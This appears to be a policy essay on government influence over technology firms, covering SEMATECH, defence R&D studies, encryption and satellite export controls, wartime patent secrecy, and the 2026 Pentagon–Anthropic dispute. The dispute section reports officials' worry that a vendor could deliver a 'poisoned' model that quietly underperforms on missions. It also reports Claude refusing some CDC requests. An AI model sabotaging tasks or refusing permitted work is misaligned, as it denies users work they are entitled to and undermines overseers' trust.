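In the 1980s American chipmakers were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that the armed forces depended on a healthy civilian chip industry and that military orders could no longer sustain one. The government responded by becoming the industry's research partner.

Fourteen American companies founded the Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology Consortium, or SEMATECH, in 1987. They included IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola and Intel, and together had more than 80 per cent of American chip production capacity. The federal government paid half of the consortium's budget of about $200 million a year, and the members paid the rest. Noyce, who had kept military money to a few per cent of Fairchild's research funding before leaving to start Intel with Moore, became SEMATECH's first chief executive. The US government took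 a stake in Intel in 2025.

The members planned to develop better manufacturing methods together, but they were direct competitors and would not share their most valuable know-how. SEMATECH gradually turned to helping chipmakers work with their equipment suppliers. William Spencer, its chief executive in 1992, said that developing specific products and processes was "the job of the member companies". The consortium also drew up shared plans for the technology the industry would need over the next five years, and helped companies agree on technical standards.

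SEMATECH's new aim was more workable because chipmakers all needed good equipment and did not compete to sell it. But some important American equipment makers still went out of the business, and members did not always buy the machines that SEMATECH had helped develop. Micron and LSI Logic left SEMATECH in 1991, and Harris left in 1992.

Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), written while Congress was considering whether to extend federal support for another five years, argued that SEMATECH's record "should serve as a warning rather than a blueprint". Federal funding continued but had ended by 1997, and the remaining members paid for SEMATECH themselves. By then it had also invited foreign chipmakers to join.

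### Whether SEMATECH needed the subsidy

The best-known study of SEMATECH's effects, *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), used financial data on all publicly traded American chip companies to test two hypotheses about the consortium. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, SEMATECH made members spend more on research they would otherwise neglect because it also benefits other companies. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it let members stop paying separately for the same research.

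SEMATECH should raise its members' research spending under the commitment hypothesis and lower it under the sharing hypothesis. Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH lowered this spending by about $300 million a year, which supports the sharing hypothesis.

The members may have learned as much for less money, so lower spending is not a sign of failure here. It does weaken the case for the subsidy, because if the members saved about $300 million a year, they would have come out ahead even after paying the whole $200 million budget. But competitors might never have agreed to cooperate without federal money, and the study can't rule that out.

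*SEMATECH Revisited*, a 2003 reassessment, is more cautious about the $300 million estimate. Irwin and Klenow had compared research spending with sales at firms from 1971 to 1993, and the reassessment calls the negative effect they found small and only marginally statistically significant. The data therefore give some support to the sharing hypothesis, but not enough to treat the estimate as precise.

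Whether SEMATECH revived the industry is a separate dispute. American chipmakers and equipment suppliers began to regain market share by the early 1990s, about when a successful programme should have shown results. Mowery attributes much of the recovery instead to Japanese companies' troubles and to new South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers, which bought a lot of American equipment.

The best evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that companies kept paying for it after the government subsidy ended, so they must have found its work with suppliers useful. But it also shows that by then they no longer needed the government's half of the funding.

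### Whether defence research displaces private research

Economists have since studied military research funding beyond the single case of SEMATECH. Their main worry is displacement, where a company takes public money for work it would have paid for anyway. Displacement is hard to measure because governments don't fund industries at random. If officials favour industries already growing, public and private spending will rise together even when neither causes the other.

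Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, used data on industries in many rich countries and on individual companies in France. To get around the problem of favouritism, they used predicted changes in each industry's defence research funding as well as the actual changes. Wars and military priorities drive much of the change in defence budgets, so the predicted changes should be less related to how well an industry is already doing.

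Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research. The extra private research also raised productivity.

Each dollar of public funding brings in more company money where companies already pay for most of the research. Suppose a government funds $10 million of an industry's research and companies fund $100 million. A 10 per cent increase in government funding costs $1 million and, if the average result applies, brings in $5 million to $6 million from companies. If the government instead funds $100 million and companies fund $10 million, the same percentage increase costs $10 million and brings in about $500,000.

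Moretti and colleagues also found that government-funded research in one country increased private research in the same industry abroad. This is good for the world, but less so for a government paying for a lead over a rival, because, in Ding and Dafoe's terms, some of the benefit doesn't stay inside the nation.

These results do not conflict with the study of SEMATECH. Unlike most defence research contracts, the consortium was meant to pool research that companies might otherwise have repeated, so a fall in members' spending could be a sign that it worked.

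### Open calls and narrow specifications

The terms of military funding can matter more than the amount. In *Opening Up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied the US Air Force's research awards to small businesses. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specifies the product it wants, while in open ones, companies propose how their technology could help. From 2018 the Air Force ran both kinds at the same time, which allowed a fair comparison.

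Winners might do better than losers because they were better companies to begin with. Howell and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, comparing applicants that only just won with applicants that only just lost the same competition, based on administrative records from 2003 to 2019. These companies should be much alike, so any later difference between them is probably due to the award.

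Open awards increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology but produced more lock-in, in which winners tended to keep winning awards from the same programme. Open competitions attracted newer companies, but Howell and colleagues present evidence that the freedom to propose an idea had a separate effect.

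The results support Noyce's instinct, though they come from small awards to small companies. An open call makes more sense when officials know the problem but not which technology will solve it. It would be a poor way to order a guidance computer that has to fit a particular missile. The study compares only companies near the cutoff for winning an award, so it is less informative about the strongest applicants.

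### From 51 prime contractors to five

Companies that do mostly military work can become dependent on one buyer. The United States had 51 prime contractors in aerospace and defence in the early 1990s and only five by 2022, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). Prime contractors deal directly with the government and manage the smaller suppliers. Defense One (2022) lists the remaining five as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The number of companies supplying tactical missiles fell from 13 in 1990 to three in 2022.

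The Pentagon encouraged these mergers. Military budgets fell after the Cold War, and officials feared there would be too little money to sustain so many companies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What's Left of the Defense Industry*. Losing one competition could decide a company's future. In 1996 McDonnell Douglas, which had built the F-15 fighter, was eliminated from the contest to build the next generation of fighters, and it soon merged with Boeing.

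This is a problem for both sides because the companies still have one main customer, and that customer now has few alternatives if a supplier raises its prices or fails to deliver. The Pentagon's 2022 report calls for closer scrutiny of mergers, the opposite of the policy in the 1990s.

The fall from 51 to 5 somewhat overstates the loss of competition, because many of the companies that merged made different things. It also doesn't prove that military specifications caused the mergers, since the budget cuts would have forced some companies out anyway. But a company that makes only tactical missiles can't replace lost military orders with civilian ones. Chipmakers were safer because they could use the same factories and skills to supply computer makers. By the 1990s the military accounted for less than 10 per cent of American chip sales, so even a large cut in its orders would not have threatened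 the industry.

### When military work did not hold firms back

A company could exceed Noyce's limit of a few per cent and still keep a civilian business. The federal government paid for 59 per cent of the computer research at seven large American companies between 1949 and 1959. One of them, IBM, supplied more than 50 large computers for SAGE, the Air Force's air-defence network, and went on to dominate the commercial computer market.

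IBM avoided the trouble that Noyce described at Texas Instruments partly because it already sold office machines to businesses across the country. It knew what those customers needed and had the sales staff to reach them. Government orders could reduce the risk of a product that IBM also meant to sell to businesses. When IBM was deciding whether to put its 650 computer into full production, it forecast sales of 250, including 50 to the federal government, but it eventually sold 1,800.

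## Encryption and satellites: what security controls cost private firms

The US government helped its chipmakers by buying from them, but in encryption and satellites it mostly restricted whom American companies could sell to. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can read it. After the Second World War, mainly armed forces and governments bought it, so the State Department put it on the munitions list, a register of military goods that nobody may export without a licence.

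### Encryption as a munition

American export law treated munitions much more strictly than dual-use goods, as Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). The Commerce Department handled dual-use goods and considered whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. The State Department handled munitions and could refuse an export even if the buyer would then go to another country. Munitions licences took weeks or months to approve. Each covered a particular product and a particular customer, but companies that sold software through resellers often did not know who the final customer was.

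By the 1970s encryption was no longer only a military technology. IBM had developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for its own sensitive but unclassified data. Academic researchers, including Diffie, had invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key. The NSA hoped for legal control over such research, similar to the "born secret" rule for atomic data. It expected a committee to recommend this, but the committee proposed only that researchers send the agency their papers voluntarily.

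Officials therefore concentrated on products, and their export limits also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, the two had to work together, and foreign customers would know they were getting the inferior product. As a result, many companies left strong encryption out altogether. Diffie and Landau, who worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls, think officials came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one.

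The security services had a serious case for restricting encryption. The NSA's interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. When few people encrypt their messages, encryption itself marks a message as interesting. If most people encrypted theirs, even weak encryption would overwhelm the system, because the agency would have to break each message before it could tell whether the message was worth keeping. Police worried more narrowly that a court-ordered wiretap would be useless if nobody could decode the call. Both losses were externalities, because software companies had no commercial reason to take them into account.

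### What the key-length limits meant

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on quick export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the search time, so the 56-bit keys used in DES would take 65,536 times as long, or more than 5,000 years on the same computer.

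A month's protection might be enough for a message about a lunch appointment, but not for a product plan or a personnel file. The limit also had a drawback for the NSA, which could easily break one 40-bit message but not millions of them in real time.

Some companies made two versions of their products. Netscape, for example, offered a web browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and one with 40-bit keys to foreigners. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the short keys designed for export in the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

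### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise that would give Americans stronger encryption and give the police a way to read it. Government engineers had designed the Clipper chip, which scrambled telephone calls with an 80-bit key. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) and a technical summary by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993), describe a system called key escrow, in which someone else holds a spare key:

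1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key and split it into two parts. Two separate organisations each stored one part.
2. During a call, the chip also sent its serial number and the key for that call, both in encrypted form.
3. Police who intercepted the call used the serial number to identify the chip, then showed both organisations their legal authority for the wiretap.
4. With both parts, the police could rebuild the chip's permanent key, recover the key for the call and listen to it.

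Because the key was split, no single dishonest employee could unlock anyone's calls. The administration stressed that police gained no new power to wiretap and that using the chip was voluntary. It tried to create a market by buying several thousand devices, and a presidential directive (White House, 1993) required the Attorney General to pay for them from a fund of forfeited assets.

The same day, the digital-rights group EFF (1993) objected that officials had chosen their solution before any public discussion and would use their leverage to make every telephone manufacturer adopt it. The government also kept the encryption algorithm secret, though it offered to let outside experts inspect it. Because the system was voluntary, criminals could avoid it by buying something else. When asked whether it would restrict other strong encryption if Clipper failed, the White House said this was a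 question for its policy review.

The government made the Clipper chip a federal standard in February 1994, but few people bought it. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the feature that gave police access and keep the encryption. Foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose keys were held by the US government. Clipper's failure suggests that a security agency can't easily create demand for a product when the feature that sets it apart benefits the agency and not the buyer. The armed forces had created demand for microchips by buying them, but civilian customers also wanted microchips once they were cheap enough.

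### Bernstein and the end of the controls

Controls on encryption software were hard to enforce because programmers could publish it. The American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program as a book, in a typeface that computers could scan easily, and the government did not try to stop it. Officials maintained that they could control the same code in electronic form.

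Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption algorithm as a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction in court. He argued that requiring a licence to publish code online violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A district court agreed in 1996, as did a panel of the federal appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but before they did, the government relaxed its rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. As with *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb, officials avoided a final ruling that might have gone against them. Whether such licensing rules violate the First Amendment is still unsettled as Washington applies export law to AI models.

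The retreat had begun in 1996, when President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. That summer the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended looser controls. Opponents of the controls had expected its panel of sixteen experts to side with the government, because many were former officials and thirteen had security clearances. The panel instead concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Its conclusion is the best evidence against the security services' case, because most of the panel could see classified information.

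The administration still tried to save key escrow under the new name "key recovery". For 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a recovery system. In the summer of 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. The administration dropped the recovery condition that September, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

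Meanwhile, Congress was moving towards a law that would have taken the decision away from the president. Vice President Al Gore, who needed Silicon Valley's support in the coming election, announced in September 1999 that the administration would relax the export controls. Under the rules of January 2000, key length hardly mattered, and a company could export a mass-market product after a single government review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for national communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets. In July they dropped the licence requirement for exports to the European Union and several other allies, after the EU ended its own internal controls.

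The export limits were also hurting the government. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the limits discouraged companies from making it secure enough.

Diffie and Landau concede that the controls kept strong encryption from spreading for about forty of the controls' fifty years. Most of the intelligence this produced is secret, and the cost to industry is also uncertain. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* warned of up to $60 billion in lost sales by the end of the 1990s, but the government relaxed the rules before anyone could test that forecast. Diffie and Landau's account suggests that the controls cost American companies little when those companies had few foreign customers and competitors, but became expensive once they had many of both. A government that restricts a new technology should therefore expect to revise its rules as the market grows.

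### RSA's contract with the NSA

The NSA remained interested in commercial encryption after the rules were relaxed. In December 2013, Joseph Menn of Reuters revealed in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the agency had arranged a $10 million contract with RSA, which had made the 40-bit deal and later campaigned against Clipper. RSA had made a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies used to build encryption into their products.

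Encryption programs need random numbers to make keys that nobody can guess. Dual_EC_DRBG calculated its numbers from two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the NSA had supplied the points. Anyone who knew a secret relationship between them had a backdoor, meaning a hidden way to predict the generator's output from a short sample. Three months before Menn's story, the *New York Times* had reported that documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed the agency had created a backdoor. NIST, which had approved the generator as a standard, then told people to stop using it.

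The $10 million was a large sum for RSA's BSAFE division, which had only $27.5 million in annual revenue, according to Tom's Guide's *NSA Paid RSA $10 Million to Use Flawed Security Standard*. In a statement reproduced by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, RSA "categorically" denied entering a secret contract to use a generator that it knew was flawed. This denial does not rule out that the company took money for a generator it believed was sound. RSA also said, as quoted by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier in *NSA Spying*, that it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in improving encryption. Some of the relationship was public. RSA announced in 2006 that the NSA had selected BSAFE for a classified project, according to Computerworld.

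Even on RSA's own account, its closeness to the NSA harmed it. The NSA was a customer, an adviser on standards and a spy service that wanted to read other people's messages, and RSA could not tell which role lay behind the agency's advice. Several researchers cancelled their talks at the company's 2014 conference, and EFF wrote that the supposed victory in the encryption disputes of the 1990s had been an illusion. RSA's business depended on its customers' trust, so the damage to its reputation was serious, though nobody can reliably put a price on it.

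### The elliptic-curve seeds

The NSA had also supplied numbers for a more important standard, and cryptographers wondered for decades whether those hid a backdoor too. The standard, which NIST published in 2000, included a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use to sign and encrypt data and that now help to secure much of the web. Designers produced each curve by feeding a starting number, or seed, into a hash function, which scrambles it in a way that nobody can practically reverse. Hashing stops a designer from simply picking a weak curve, but a designer with a secret method of attack could try seeds until one produced a vulnerable curve. The NSA never explained where its seeds came from.

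The best available explanation had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise, then forgot the exact words. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the seeds instead came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's clock. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reproduced the result with his own program in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a clock reading in the early hours of 16 August 1997, Greenwich time.

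The finding makes deliberate sabotage very unlikely because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the agency could have chosen any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed, it would have had about a billion options, or 2^30. In 2017 Tanja Lange and Bernstein, who won the 1990s court rulings, described how a designer might find a rare weak curve, but their method needed about 2^70 options, roughly a trillion times as many. The same procedure produces about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, for reasons that remain unexplained, but Valsorda's calculation already allows for this difference.

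Practitioners had mostly trusted the curves anyway, but Valsorda thinks the speculation damaged confidence in sound encryption. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026), the mathematician John D. Cook finds the suspicion understandable because the NSA had put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The agency could have prevented most of the suspicion in 1997 by recording how it made the seeds and publishing the method.

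### Satellites on the munitions list

Satellite makers lost business because of a sudden change in export law. In the early 1990s the State and Commerce Departments divided responsibility for exports of commercial communications satellites, and in 1996 President Clinton gave it to Commerce. American companies were then launching satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After one of these rockets crashed in 1996, American engineers helped investigate, and a House committee later concluded that their advice could help China build more reliable missiles. Congress put all commercial satellites and their components on the munitions list from March 1999, which made them subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

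The rules affected far more than sales to China. A company might need a licence to talk to a foreign customer's engineers, brief an insurer or discuss a design with its own foreign employees, according to an industry paper published by SpaceNews. The State Department had too few staff for the extra work, and approval could take several months longer. Satellite Today (2000) reported that by September 2000 European manufacturers were looking for suppliers at home, which especially threatened small American parts makers. Alcatel, a European company, announced an "ITAR-free" satellite with no controlled American components, which its customers could launch on a Chinese rocket without US approval.

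The American share of the world satellite market fell from 75 to 45 per cent in less than two years, according to a trade group quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000). Breaking Defense cites a later estimate that it fell from about 70 per cent to less than 30 per cent by 2008. Alcatel's share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to more than 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review.

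Estimates of lost sales vary widely. In an official survey summarised by the think tank CSIS, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or nearly $600 million a year. This was 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1 per cent of its total revenue, since the US government was by far its largest customer. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. Both figures depend on companies that wanted the rules changed. They also measure different things, because the survey counted only sales that companies attributed to licensing.

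It is unclear how much of the decline the export rules caused. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after 1999, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. The Space Review estimates total losses at $2.5 billion to $6 billion, including the Chinese market, but satellite executives told it that American companies had lost only three to six contracts outside China because of the rules. If customers worldwide ordered about 20 large satellites a year, six contracts over five years would be 6 per cent of the market. That can't explain a 30-point drop, though the count may miss customers who never asked an American company for a bid.

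Lost sales are also a poor measure of the cost to the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* notes that controls have other economic effects, good and bad. Engineers who don't build a satellite for a French customer may do other useful work. Congress also intended some of the lost sales, because it did not want China to have the technology.

The business that companies lost in friendly countries is the harder cost to justify. A law signed in January 2013 let the president move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, and most commercial communications satellites returned to it in 2014. Exports to China remained banned, so the government ended up with a narrower rule aimed at the original problem, and it could probably have started with one. The correction took fifteen years, and some customers may not return. In 2011, William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department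 official who led a trade group, called the market share "permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*.

### Secret patents in the Second World War

Besides using export controls to restrict sales to foreigners, a government can issue a secrecy order that forbids a company from telling anyone about its own invention. In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office issue such orders when publication might harm national defence. When the office issued an order, it suspended the patent application. An inventor who disclosed the idea could lose the patent and, from 1941, faced up to two years in prison. Inventors could not appeal, but they could offer their work to the government and seek payment later.

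The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications, in fields such as radar, encryption and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them together in November 1945. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economic historian Daniel Gross identified 8,475 of the affected applications in government archives and followed the 6,353 that had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

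Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war by the share of their wartime applications that had been made secret. Companies with a higher share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Small companies probably did less research in those fields. They may instead have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks that such a change would have shown up more in large companies.

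Measuring the effect on later inventions was harder, because officials had picked the more important applications to keep secret. Gross got around this by using the programme's sudden end, which meant that an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years but one from early 1945 for only months. He compared both with ordinary patents from the same field and year, counting how often later patents cited them. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Applications that officials had examined but not made secret showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy was the cause.

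The missing citations would mainly have come from patents filed three or four years later. Researchers eventually returned to the secret ideas, but Gross describes a "lost generation" of inventions based on them. Secrecy had no detectable effect on contractors' patents, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret work with military suppliers.

Gross also searched the product catalogues of DuPont, which built Hanford, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

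There is good evidence that the orders achieved their immediate aim of keeping the inventions out of print. New technical words from secret patents were no more common than other new words in books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. It is unclear whether this secrecy changed the war, since Germany and Japan might have had the same ideas or been unable to use them.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent the government's power to keep patent applications secret, but added a yearly review and a right of appeal. Officials now use the power sparingly, issuing 1,171 secrecy orders on 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. Two wartime encryption applications stayed secret until 2000, the year the government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption.

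*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes restrictions on some AI research, cites the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and the old encryption controls as precedents. Both support the legal power to impose such restrictions, but the Act works best when only the inventor knows about the invention, and the encryption controls became unworkable once programmers in other countries could write the same software.

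## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who sets the terms of use

In early 2026 Anthropic was willing to sell Claude to the Pentagon but wanted to limit how the military used it. The Pentagon objected, and when negotiations failed, it declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one of them.

### From contract to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), mostly from undisputed evidence.

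Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even to conduct offensive cyber operations. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The term lets the military use a purchased model for anything the law allows, whatever the vendor's policy. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and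 autonomous killing.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and exclude it from those systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

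Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

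The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and on 9 March Anthropic went to court.

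### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon objected to a vendor having any say in lawful military operations. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to respond. Congress and the courts already restrict what the armed forces may do, and Ben Thompson argued that voters can't remove Amodei. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier of mission-critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

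Officials also feared that Anthropic might change a model the military depended on. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the company wrote, and it could train a later version to hold back on missions the company disliked. The department might not notice, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights. At a court hearing, a government lawyer said the worry was that Anthropic would "manipulate the software", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

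The government pointed to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Later an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

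The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage an operation is weak. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and can't change a model or switch it off once it is on the department's systems. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test it first. The public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. Before the ban, Amodei also told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

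The government later told Lin that live access to the model was "not DoW's true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" future version. Anthropic could do this in principle, but so could any supplier of a model that nobody can fully inspect. Anthropic differed from other suppliers mainly in saying openly what it would not allow.

The argument about command is much stronger. A military that has to negotiate over lawful uses during a war has a real problem, even if the supplier is honest and its objections are reasonable.

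### Anthropic's case

In his public refusal, Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude wasn't good enough to use in autonomous weapons. Language models make mistakes, and the mistakes matter more when a model acts without people checking its work. Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that it could not reliably choose and attack targets by itself.

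A responsible manufacturer tells its customers about such limits. Aircraft makers publish the speed above which a wing may fail, and air forces don't regard this as a veto. But the pilot is still free to exceed the limit in an emergency. The Pentagon had grounds to object because Anthropic wanted a binding promise, not just a warning.

The argument about surveillance is more about gaps in the law than about reliability. Amodei wrote that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can, for example, buy commercial records of people's movements without a warrant. This was less worrying when analysts had time to examine only a few people, but an AI model could combine scattered records into a profile of almost everyone. A promise to do only what is lawful offers little protection if the law doesn't cover what the technology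 makes possible.

Amodei may well be right that there is a gap in the law, but that gap is a better argument for Congress to pass a new law than for a company to set the rules itself. Anthropic could reply that Congress had not acted and that contract terms were the only limits it could set. But Anthropic did not object only on engineering grounds. It also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so officials had some reason to doubt that better test results would change the company's mind.

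Anthropic's best argument against the designation is that it did not try to make the Pentagon keep using Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Hegseth had said the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns. Dean Ball's suggestion to simply cancel the contract was therefore practical, and it would have avoided the dispute over sabotage.

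### The two supply chain laws

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes with similar wording. Congress wrote 10 U.S.C. 3252 after warnings in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military networks to attack. It passed 41 U.S.C. 4713 in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applies to federal agencies more widely. The legal dispute depends largely on a few differences between them:

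| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology products |
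| Required finding | No less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Main check on the secretary | An explanation to Congress | Advance notice to the supplier, unless the need is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review these decisions |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

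Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic had no basis in either law. The government conceded in California that no statute authorised the order, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

### The California ruling

Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. In her view, Congress was concerned with hidden attacks by hostile suppliers, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She wrote that reading the law otherwise would let the secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

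The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress didn't discuss any. Under the department's own rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have written the risk assessment. Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract, which gave him a conflict of interest.

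Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had accepted similar limits for two years without calling them a security risk. It kept negotiating with Anthropic after deciding that the company was dangerous, while other officials discussed using Mythos to protect government systems.

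The law required the government to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin decided that the government had not shown this. One reason was the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. By that reasoning, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. The company lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and officials can still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

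### The D.C. Circuit ruling and Henderson's dissent

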